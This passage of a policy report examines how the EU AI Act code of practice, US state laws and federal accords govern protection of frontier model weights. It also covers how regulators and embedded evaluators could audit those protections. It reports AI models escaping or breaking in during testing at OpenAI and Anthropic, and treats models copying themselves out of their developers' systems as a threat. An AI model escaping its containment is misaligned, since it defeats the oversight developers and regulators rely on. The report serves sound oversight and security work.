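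The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. In a statement published with it, they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover more than the most advanced models, because by some estimates hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let providers contest it quickly. Their advice seems right for a rule about weight security, since guarding a model far behind the frontier does little for public safety and would take up a small regulator's time.

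The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### Which attackers a developer must plan for

The code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal has to include at least "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", because the glossary treats a list that follows the word "including" as a minimum.

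The glossary then defines the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is RAND's description of a crime syndicate, OC3. RAND puts insiders in the same class. The code's minimum goal is therefore to stop much the same attackers that RAND's SL3 should withstand, although the code mentions neither OC3 nor SL3 and does not require RAND's SL3 measures.

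If the ratings that the *Financial Times* reported are accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic are either barely meeting their own commitment or narrowly missing it.

The definition of an insider could be a particular problem for Anthropic. The code covers hostile operations by anyone with access to sensitive resources, including senior managers, senior researchers and spies who have infiltrated the company. It also covers accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only "basic" insider risk, though the company may have other protections or may argue that its goal is broader than ASL-3. But if the AI Office reads the definition literally, a company that leaves out the engineers who work with the weights has not set the goal it promised.

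The code doesn't list foreign states among the attackers. They count, if at all, as "other expected threat actors", which the company has to identify in light of what its models can do now and what they will probably be able to do. A developer whose model can find unknown software flaws should surely expect a state to want it. But by Anthropic's account, every signatory would immediately fail to comply if regulators insisted on including the most sophisticated states, so regulators will probably be slow to insist. Under the current wording, they can demand more later without amending the code.

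### The listed measures and how to depart from them

An appendix pairs each security objective with one or more measures. For unreleased weights, the measures include:

- a secure register of every device and place that stores a copy
- an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
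- a check at least every six months of who and what may reach the weights
- limits on the rate of output from interfaces that touch the weights
- background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might get it
- isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

"Unreleased" most naturally means that the company hasn't published the weights for download, so a model sold through an API still has unreleased weights. This reading fits the code, under which the duty to protect a model lasts until the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. If "unreleased" meant only models not yet on sale, the copies on the public service would lose most of this protection on launch day.

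A signatory may depart from any listed measure, for example because its computers are set up differently, but it must use another measure that achieves the same objective and justify the choice to the AI Office. The developer of a popular service, which can't set a very low limit on output, could argue that it reduces the risk of theft by rechecking a sample of its answers, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes so fast, but the AI Office needs strong technical skills to judge whether such substitutes are good enough.

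The appendix contains few numbers. It calls for a limit on how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces but, unlike RAND, gives no figure. It sets no rate for outgoing data. It also doesn't mention two-person approval or a minimum number of independent layers of defence, both of which RAND expects at SL3. Developers may introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. Even a developer that has every item on the list could fall short of SL3. However, it would also have to meet its Security Goal, and completing the list doesn't by itself prove that it has.

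### What testing the code requires

The rules on model red-teaming are stricter. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would, using suitable tools, computing power and further training of the model. This addresses the problem of tests that understate a model's abilities because the budget was too small. Testers should also get access to a version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal activity. Under the code, at least 20 working days of testing is suitable for most risks and methods.

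With two exemptions, Appendix 3.5 requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators rather than rely on in-house tests alone. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition doesn't forbid payment, but a testing company that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, because its developer built it to score higher. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The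 reference model must usually have been through the code's full risk assessment, but a model that went on sale before the code appeared is also acceptable if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office. Qualified testers are scarce, and the trouble at Irregular in 2026 showed how many developers relied on one firm. But the exemption could let a developer release a dangerous model without outside tests after a month of searching. It would be safer to let the AI Office nominate a tester in such cases.

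Once a model is on sale, signatories must give independent researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. This would partly provide the safe reporting route that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found missing.

The code's wording on security red-teaming is much weaker. It calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check network and physical access, but doesn't specify who should do it. It requires independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company initially judges for itself. So a signatory must have outsiders test what its model can do, unless an exemption applies, but may often test the protection of its weights itself. This difference is odd, because a company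 has at least as much reason to overrate its security as to underrate its model's dangers.

### What the regulator gets to see

Before a model goes on the market, the developer must complete a Model Report covering the test results, the Security Goal, every security measure, and how far those measures follow recognised guidance. The code cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to naming a security level, but it only requires a comparison, so a developer could write that it meets SL2 and explain why it considers that sufficient.

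The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by launch day, but signatories don't need its approval to launch. They commit to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or a better model is about to replace the current one.

These reports are an obvious target for spies because together they describe how several leading developers guard their weights. The European Commission requires companies to submit them through a dedicated platform meant to keep them confidential. The public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

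If someone steals model weights, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. The same deadline applies if someone gains unauthorised access to the weights or the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. For disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Because the deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of a possible incident, a developer that monitors its systems poorly may never have to report anything.

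### Models with published weights

The EU does not forbid open-weight models, and developers no longer have to protect weights once they have published them. Before then, they must protect them like the weights of any other model. This makes sense because developers may still discover a danger in testing and decide not to publish.

Developers who publish the weights of a model with systemic risk must still test it, because the AI Act's lighter rules for free and open-source models don't apply. The code also requires safeguards to withstand attacks on the model as released, including fine-tuning. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model would therefore have to show that the risks are acceptable without relying on the model's refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

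A closed model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief has little to gain from a model worse than a free one. The wording does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than the best open one at most tasks but better at designing viruses. The code's rules require it to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so the exemption should not cover such a model, but the AI Office ought to say so.

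The exemption can also reduce the number of models the duty covers without any decision by a regulator. Each time somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, every less capable closed model becomes exempt.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require specific changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

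Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models in use. She did not name the developers it had asked. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

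Press reports often mention requests to more than 30 companies, as in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq connect that number with questions about copyright and training data, which were separate from those about security. Nobody has published the number of developers that had to explain how they guard their weights.

Article 91 of the Act (reproduced by Better Regulation) lets the Commission demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A company that ignores a request faces a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The Commission may also interview employees during an investigation and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). An employee could reveal a forgotten copy of the weights that a written request might miss.

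The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing then became the first serious case. The Commission questioned both companies in the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, and it had not fined anyone.

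Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

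The scope of the research exemption matters greatly for weights because a developer's most valuable model is often one it hasn't released yet. If the exemption covers such a model completely, the Act's security duty would begin only at launch, and the model could be stolen months earlier without the developer having broken EU law. The code plainly applies to unreleased weights and to the period before launch, but it is voluntary and can't extend the statute's reach. The better reading is that the exemption doesn't cancel a duty that expressly mentions development, though only a court can settle the question.

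The AI Office is small for this work. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, and Fortune reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

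### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to subjects including testing for catastrophic risks, the use of outside assessors, and cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

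That wording covers tampering as well as theft, and insiders as well as outsiders, and is clearer than Article 55 on both points. But the company only has to describe its approach. It doesn't have to plan for any particular attacker or hire an outside tester, as long as its framework says what it does. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

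A developer must follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a security promise that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable. The developer can weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact details to protect its security, as Anthropic did with the caveats about its own controls, if it explains what kind of information it removed.

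SB 53 is weakest on thefts of model weights that cause no obvious harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model for its own use, it would probably cause no injuries that anyone could trace to the theft. A developer that had signed the EU's code would have to report the theft to the EU within five days, but might never have to report it to California. California could close this gap by deleting the few words that make death or injury a condition.

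New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, so it also relies on each developer's published framework. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could be the law's most useful feature, because financial regulators have long examined companies' cybersecurity.

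Other state measures address the lack of outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then gain some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors. None of these measures sets a security level either. An auditor can usefully confirm that a company follows its published plan, but someone still has to decide whether the plan is good enough.

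### Would the fines change a developer's decision?

In the earlier example of an underinvesting company, a security measure cost $300 million a year but saved the company only $120 million. Now add a fine F, and let q be the chance each year that the company has to pay it if it goes without the measure. The company will buy the measure if

Δp × L + q × F > C

so q × F has to be more than $180 million.

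California's maximum of $1 million can't achieve this, even if the fine is certain. The state would have to prove 180 separate violations every year. Under the AI Act, a developer with yearly sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If we ignore the difference between euros and dollars, the fine would tip the decision once the company saw a 30% chance of paying the maximum. (The alternative maximum of €15 million, which cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also reports, matters only for companies with sales below €500 million.)

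A 30% chance is far higher than any developer would now expect, because the Commission has yet to fine anyone under these rules. But developers also have other reasons to comply. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer much more than 3% of its sales, and a public finding that it had broken its own security promises would embarrass it in front of customers and investors. California's law may work mainly through such embarrassment.

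### Federal commitments and defence contracts

The United States has no general federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models or protect the weights. Executive Order 14110, which required reports on both, is no longer in force. The federal testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, as is the order that Trump signed that June.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. An outside auditor could find weaknesses that a company has missed or would rather not disclose. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that dropped its auditor would face criticism, not a fine.

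Defence purchasing rules may prove more demanding. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys, and to include the framework in its contracting rules. The framework must address risks including insiders, tampering and theft. A buyer can set a required level of security more easily than a legislature can, because it has to satisfy only itself and can refuse contracts to companies that fall short. The department's rules would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the military, though most of the leading American developers want government business.

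### Britain and China

Britain has a highly capable testing body, UK AISI, but no frontier AI statute to support it. The EU code's drafters praised UK AISI for recruiting leading experts although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Developers give it access by agreement and could withdraw it.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is a duty to test, and the regulator can enforce it by keeping a product off the market. The assessment mainly covers the model's output to users, so passing it is not evidence that the company could protect the weights from theft.

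## How could a regulator check that the safeguards work?

A regulator could check most of the safeguards by comparing a developer's documents with what its computers and staff do. It would need to send its own inspectors, or outsiders it trusts, because companies in other industries have often been wrong about their own security.

In 2025, Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in eight American security regimes (they say seven but list eight). The regimes protect hazardous chemicals, the electricity grid, nuclear power plants, classified information held by contractors, other sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment card data. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few of the interviewees worked for AI developers at the time.

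### Four ways to check

These regimes use four main methods to check whether an organisation is following the rules. The table gives examples of how each might apply to model weights.

| Method | Example for model weights | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspectors compare the list of people who may read the weights with the system's settings | Changes after the inspectors leave |
| Reports with spot checks | The developer reports attempted thefts, and the regulator investigates some of them | Attempts the developer didn't notice or chose not to report |
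| Automated monitoring | Software confirms every day that the limit on outgoing data is working | Machines that nobody connected to the software |
| Self-attestation | The head of security signs a statement that every copy needs two people's approval | Honest mistakes as well as lies |

Regulators usually combine several methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, makes plant operators report security problems and sends more inspectors to plants with serious or repeated ones. The payment card and cloud schemes use automated scans to decide which companies to examine more closely.

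Self-attestation costs a regulator almost nothing, which makes it tempting when there are many organisations to watch. The American rules on health records cover more than a million organisations, so the health department can't visit them all.

### Where the checks failed

For years the health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments, and seldom audited anyone without a complaint or a reported breach. According to Mitch and colleagues, when it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked even basic protection for electronic records.

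The Defense Department had a similar experience. It let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, until audits of a sample in 2019 found that some lacked required controls. Some didn't ask staff for a second proof of identity at login, and some protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

These contractors weren't necessarily lying. Anthropic mistakenly believed for eleven months that its biological-weapons filters were running on its own contractors' conversations, and would presumably have signed a statement saying so in good faith. A signed statement is useful mainly because it gives somebody a reason to check and makes a later lie easier to punish.

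Automated checks can fail too. Researchers tested the scanners used to certify companies under the payment card standard and found that some did not reliably detect known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

A regulator also needs enough inspectors. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing the health rules fell by 30%, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. At one point there were only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found its audits too narrow to show whether electronic records were well protected. The cloud scheme was so slow to approve new providers that some federal agencies used unapproved services, so a shortage of assessors can push people towards unchecked products.

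Inspectors achieve little if companies can ignore their findings. The electricity industry set its own voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. After the 2003 blackout, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to impose penalties.

A regulator of frontier AI would have a much easier job in one respect, because there are so few developers. If 60 inspectors covered ten companies, there would be six inspectors for each company.

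Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime produces the best security, because organisations publish too little about how well they are protected. Their cases are good evidence that self-assessment can fail badly, since auditors later saw the results. The cases are much weaker evidence that audits keep intruders out, because a company can pass an audit and still be vulnerable to an attack the auditor didn't consider.

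### Four approaches for AI

Mitch and colleagues then describe four ways to improve security at AI developers, and rate each one:

| Approach | Who takes part | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
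| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Developers that want the government's help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first approach, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a plan to defend against attacks by states, and would face regular audits and government break-in tests. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations would have yearly audits, and developers of smaller models could certify themselves. Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and executives, and compare the written plans with what they saw. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees could report violations in confidence.

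A developer that failed an inspection would first have to fix the problem, perhaps within 30 days for a critical fault and 90 for a moderate one. If it didn't, the regulator could fine it or halt its training of frontier models. For the worst violations, the researchers suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by, say, $5 million a day. In the earlier example of an underinvesting company, the threat of a fine had to be worth more than $180 million a year for a security measure to pay for itself. The fine would reach that amount in 34 days. The researchers would cap the total at a fixed share of revenue, for example 2%. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that cap would be $400 million, which is still more than the $180 million in the example.

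The second approach relies on the government's power as a customer. An outside assessor would examine developers, and those approved could sell to federal agencies for a set period, such as two years, under continued monitoring. Models that analysed personnel records would need to meet RAND's SL3, those that handled law enforcement data SL4, and those that handled Secret or Top Secret data SL5. But RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for a frontier developer. Unless that has changed, no developer could obtain the highest approval, and agencies would be tempted to bypass the scheme, as some did with cloud services.

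Under the third approach, developers would form a consortium that set standards, accredited auditors and published a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but a member that broke the rules and didn't fix the problem could lose its certification and be named publicly. The study rates the burden as light in one place and moderate in another, though it would probably depend on how strict the members chose to be. Companies competing this fiercely may struggle to agree on rules that slow them all down.

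The fourth approach leaves developers to regulate themselves. The government would help them write standards, tell them about threats, test their defences and vet their staff if they asked. This could improve security at developers that wanted it, but no one would check the others.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about what each approach could achieve, not measurements. The health rules are also a government mandate, and they went largely unenforced for years, so the "high" security rating depends on the regulator having enough skilled inspectors and being willing to use its powers. The first approach still suits the problem best, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, and neither the second nor the third covers a developer that declines to take part. Purchasing rules would be a sensible first step, since they don't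 need a new law.

### Can one employee copy the weights?

Suppose a developer tells its regulator that no single employee can copy the weights of its best model. An inspector can test this claim in about five stages, after defining its terms. "Weights" should include backups and saved training checkpoints. "Employee" should include contractors, system administrators and any AI agent that acts with an employee's permissions.

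The inspector begins with the written policy, which requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. She looks for exceptions, such as those for emergencies or for machines that only researchers use, and notes each one to test later.

Next she asks an engineer to show her the system's current settings live, because a screenshot could be months old. For every place that holds the weights, she checks who can read them, whether the system refuses a request with only one approval, and who can change that rule. If an administrator can turn the rule off, copy the file and turn the rule back on, the claim is false. She also has the developer search its storage for very large files missing from its register of copies, since the two-person rule may not apply to a forgotten copy.

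She then checks the access logs. Suppose they show 400 copies in the past three months, and she picks 60 at random to match against the approvals. If 20 of the 400 lacked a second approval, her sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If a thief had made a single unapproved copy, the chance of including it would be only 15% (60/400). Because a sample would probably miss a single theft, she should have software compare every copy with its approvals. An administrator may also have altered the log, so she compares it with a separate record that the same person can't edit, such as the network equipment's count of how much data moved.

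An inspector may learn things from interviews that no log records. She talks to engineers without their managers present and asks what they do when a training run fails at three in the morning and the second approver is asleep. If one of them admits to using a colleague's login, the two-approver rule is being broken, even though the log shows two approvals every time.

Finally, the inspector watches an employee with ordinary access to the weights, and then an administrator, try to copy a decoy file that has the same protection as the real weights. They try with one approval, with two accounts that belong to the same person, from a backup, through an AI agent, and by changing the access rule. She records which attempts the system blocks and whether the security team responds to any of them.

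If the safeguards pass these checks, the regulator can report that the people tested could not copy the model weights by the routes tested on those days. The regulator can't rule out two people conspiring to copy the weights, an unknown software flaw, or a change to the settings the following week. The regulator could return unannounced or require the developer to report any change to the two-person rule.

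### Checking a red-team report

A regulator can examine a report on a model's dangerous abilities in much the same way. It should first establish who did the testing, who paid them, and whether the developer could edit their conclusions. It should then find out whether the testers had the model with its refusals removed, how many attempts they made, and how long they worked. A report that a model could not help design a pathogen is weak evidence if the testers had two days and the same access as a customer.

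The regulator should also confirm that the testers examined the same model that was released. The developer can compute a hash of the weights at the time of the test, and the regulator can compare it with a hash of the released model's weights. The hashes may differ for innocent reasons, because developers often keep training a model after the first tests. If they differ, the developer should explain why the test results still apply.

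The regulator can check whether the result is reproducible by choosing some of the tests itself and having someone else repeat them. The numbers won't match exactly. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a second set of ten attempts will produce one success or none about 15% of the time, so a drop from three successes to one doesn't show that anybody cheated. The regulator should therefore also ask for the full records of the original attempts. It also needs the developer to keep the version of the model that the testers used, which creates another copy of the weights to guard.

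Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo tests models for deception, and is concerned here with the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, but the method would also suit claims about the security of model weights. The developer would have to make a specific claim that could be proved false, such as "no single employee can copy the weights", rather than give a general assurance that security is strong.

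### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month also called for outside evaluators or auditors.

The Hugging Face incident showed why this might help. Outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release, but the incident happened much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Many risks also depend on what the company does, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can find that out by prompting the finished product.

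Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, and another security specialist in the article called it the best news of the week. Six people could check a few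 important claims well, but the public shouldn't mistake that for an audit of the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Each organisation gets the access OpenAI agrees its project needs, less than an employee would have. METR can set its own priorities, but the first phase of its alignment work covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

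Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are good, but Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

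That restriction would have seriously hampered the inspection above. If an engineer admitted to using a colleague's login, which would look normal in the logs, the evaluator could publish the admission only if the company confirmed it. An inspector with legal powers could question other engineers and order the company to fix the problem.

Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn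 less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A law could help by protecting employees who talk to an approved evaluator. Mitch and colleagues propose such protection for those who report violations to the regulator.

So far, these arrangements mostly test how models behave. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. The results could show whether a model might try to copy itself out, but they will probably reveal little about whether a spy or a bribed engineer could steal the weights. Testing for theft is a different task that would require a team of security specialists.

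### Letting evaluators in without weakening security

Good security limits how many people can access the weights, and outside evaluators add to that number. In the earlier example of 20 employees who could copy the weights, the chance that at least one was disloyal was 33%. Giving six equally trustworthy evaluators the same access would raise that chance to 41%.

But evaluators rarely need to copy the weights. At SL3, most of the developer's own researchers can't copy them, and evaluators can work under the same rules. "Employee-like" access should therefore be fairly safe at a developer with good security, and if evaluators could use it to steal the model, hundreds of employees already could too.

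The conflict is harder to avoid when evaluators want to know what a thief could do with the model, because finding out requires retraining it. They could write the training program and have it run on the developer's machines, so that only the results leave. The developer would see the program and might guess what the test was for. The evaluators could limit this by keeping the test questions secret until the training had finished.

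The developer will also want background checks on evaluators. This is reasonable, but a company that can reject anyone as a security risk can reject its most effective critics. A government agency could do the vetting instead, as already happens at American ports, where a federal agency checks workers' identities and looks for criminal records and links to terrorism. The agency could give AI developers a pass or fail for each evaluator, and a developer that still objected would have to explain its objection to the regulator.

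Developers may be even more reluctant to let a government team try to break in. Mitch and colleagues expect them to worry about their trade secrets and about giving officials a reason to look more closely. As a first step, the researchers suggest an exercise in which the company's defenders work openly with the attackers. This would build trust between the two sides and still find weaknesses. But it couldn't show whether the defenders would notice a real attack, so it shouldn't permanently replace break-in tests.

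### Reports that would help a thief

A thief can learn from a thorough audit report which defences are weak. But if the developer keeps the report secret, the public has to take the developer's word for the result.

Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. This works if the public trusts the evaluators and the evaluators are free to say what they could not check. Apollo's right to explain the effect of OpenAI's redactions is a good precedent. An outside evaluator could likewise have read the caveats Anthropic removed from its list of controls and, without describing them, reported whether any were serious.

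For an audit of weight security, the full report could stay on an isolated system at the developer's site, where the regulator's staff would read it. A public summary could state which claims the auditors tested, what class of attacker they assumed, and how many serious faults remained after the repair deadline. The regulator could also publish a list of the most common faults across all developers without naming any company. Two American security agencies published such a list in October 2023, based on what their red teams and defensive teams had found in large organisations. Naming a company is more useful once it has missed a deadline, because the publicity gives it a reason to finish the repairs quickly.

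### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet that standard as written, but it would still have a valuable partnership to lose. A group of evaluators has argued for a better rule in an open letter, under which embedded evaluators would have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

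*AI Security Priorities* ranks methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and a specification for top-level red-teaming of AI systems and the infrastructure around them second in cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the company at the centre of several testing failures in 2026, which sells both auditing and red-teaming. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that Irregular could profit from its advice, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. The advice still seems right, because an outsider can't judge a red-team result without knowing what a good red team should have done. But Irregular should not write the specification.

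Nonprofits can avoid some of these problems by raising their own money, and Anthropic has discussed pilots on that basis. But donations may not be enough if every frontier developer needs a permanent team. A regulator could instead choose the auditors itself and pay them from fees charged to developers. The auditor would then have no reason to please the developer, although it might try to please the regulator. The federal authorisation plan in the study by Mitch and colleagues lets developers choose from a list of accredited assessors, which is cheaper to run but lets them look for a lenient assessor.

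### Too few experts, and standards that age

Few people understand both frontier AI and the methods of foreign spies, and developers can pay them far more than a government can. Government red teams are also scarce. A red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months testing another federal agency, while commercial exercises typically last two or three months. CISA lost some of its red-team staff in early 2025. A regulator should therefore save its experts for questions that need judgement, such as whether a substitute measure is as good as the original. Software can compare logs with approvals, and ordinary security auditors can check locks and logins.

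Inspectors also need a standard to check the safeguards against. When Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, they found several measures that none of the five described in detail, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and having the company's own testers regularly try to steal them. RAND's list of SL3 controls has presumably filled some of these gaps since.

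Any such list will go out of date. An independent review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer considered it relevant. The legal authority for the whole regime then expired in 2023. For AI, a law could name the attackers that developers must be able to stop and leave the measures to a separate document that officials must review every year. NIST is trying to speed up the writing of AI standards by publishing rough drafts early, but this risks the opposite problem of fixing a method in place before anyone knows whether it works.

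### Attestation as evidence

A developer could also provide some of the evidence through hardware attestation, in which the machines that hold the weights send the regulator signed reports of the software they are running. The regulator could then compare the reports with a list of approved programs. If somebody replaced the software that enforces the two-person rule, the regulator might know within minutes instead of at the next audit. The reports would also reveal much less to a thief than a written description of the developer's defences.

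Developers aren't ready to rely on confidential computing everywhere. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used it at the scale of training frontier models and serving them to the public, and called for government-funded trials. The regulator would also need experts to examine the approved software, since attestation can't show whether a program is safe.

A machine can only report on itself, so if an engineer has copied the weights to a server outside the reporting system, every registered chip will keep reporting no problems. An inspector would still have to look for that server by searching the developer's storage, checking its hardware purchases and asking the staff.

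## Does guarding weights help if capabilities spread in other ways?

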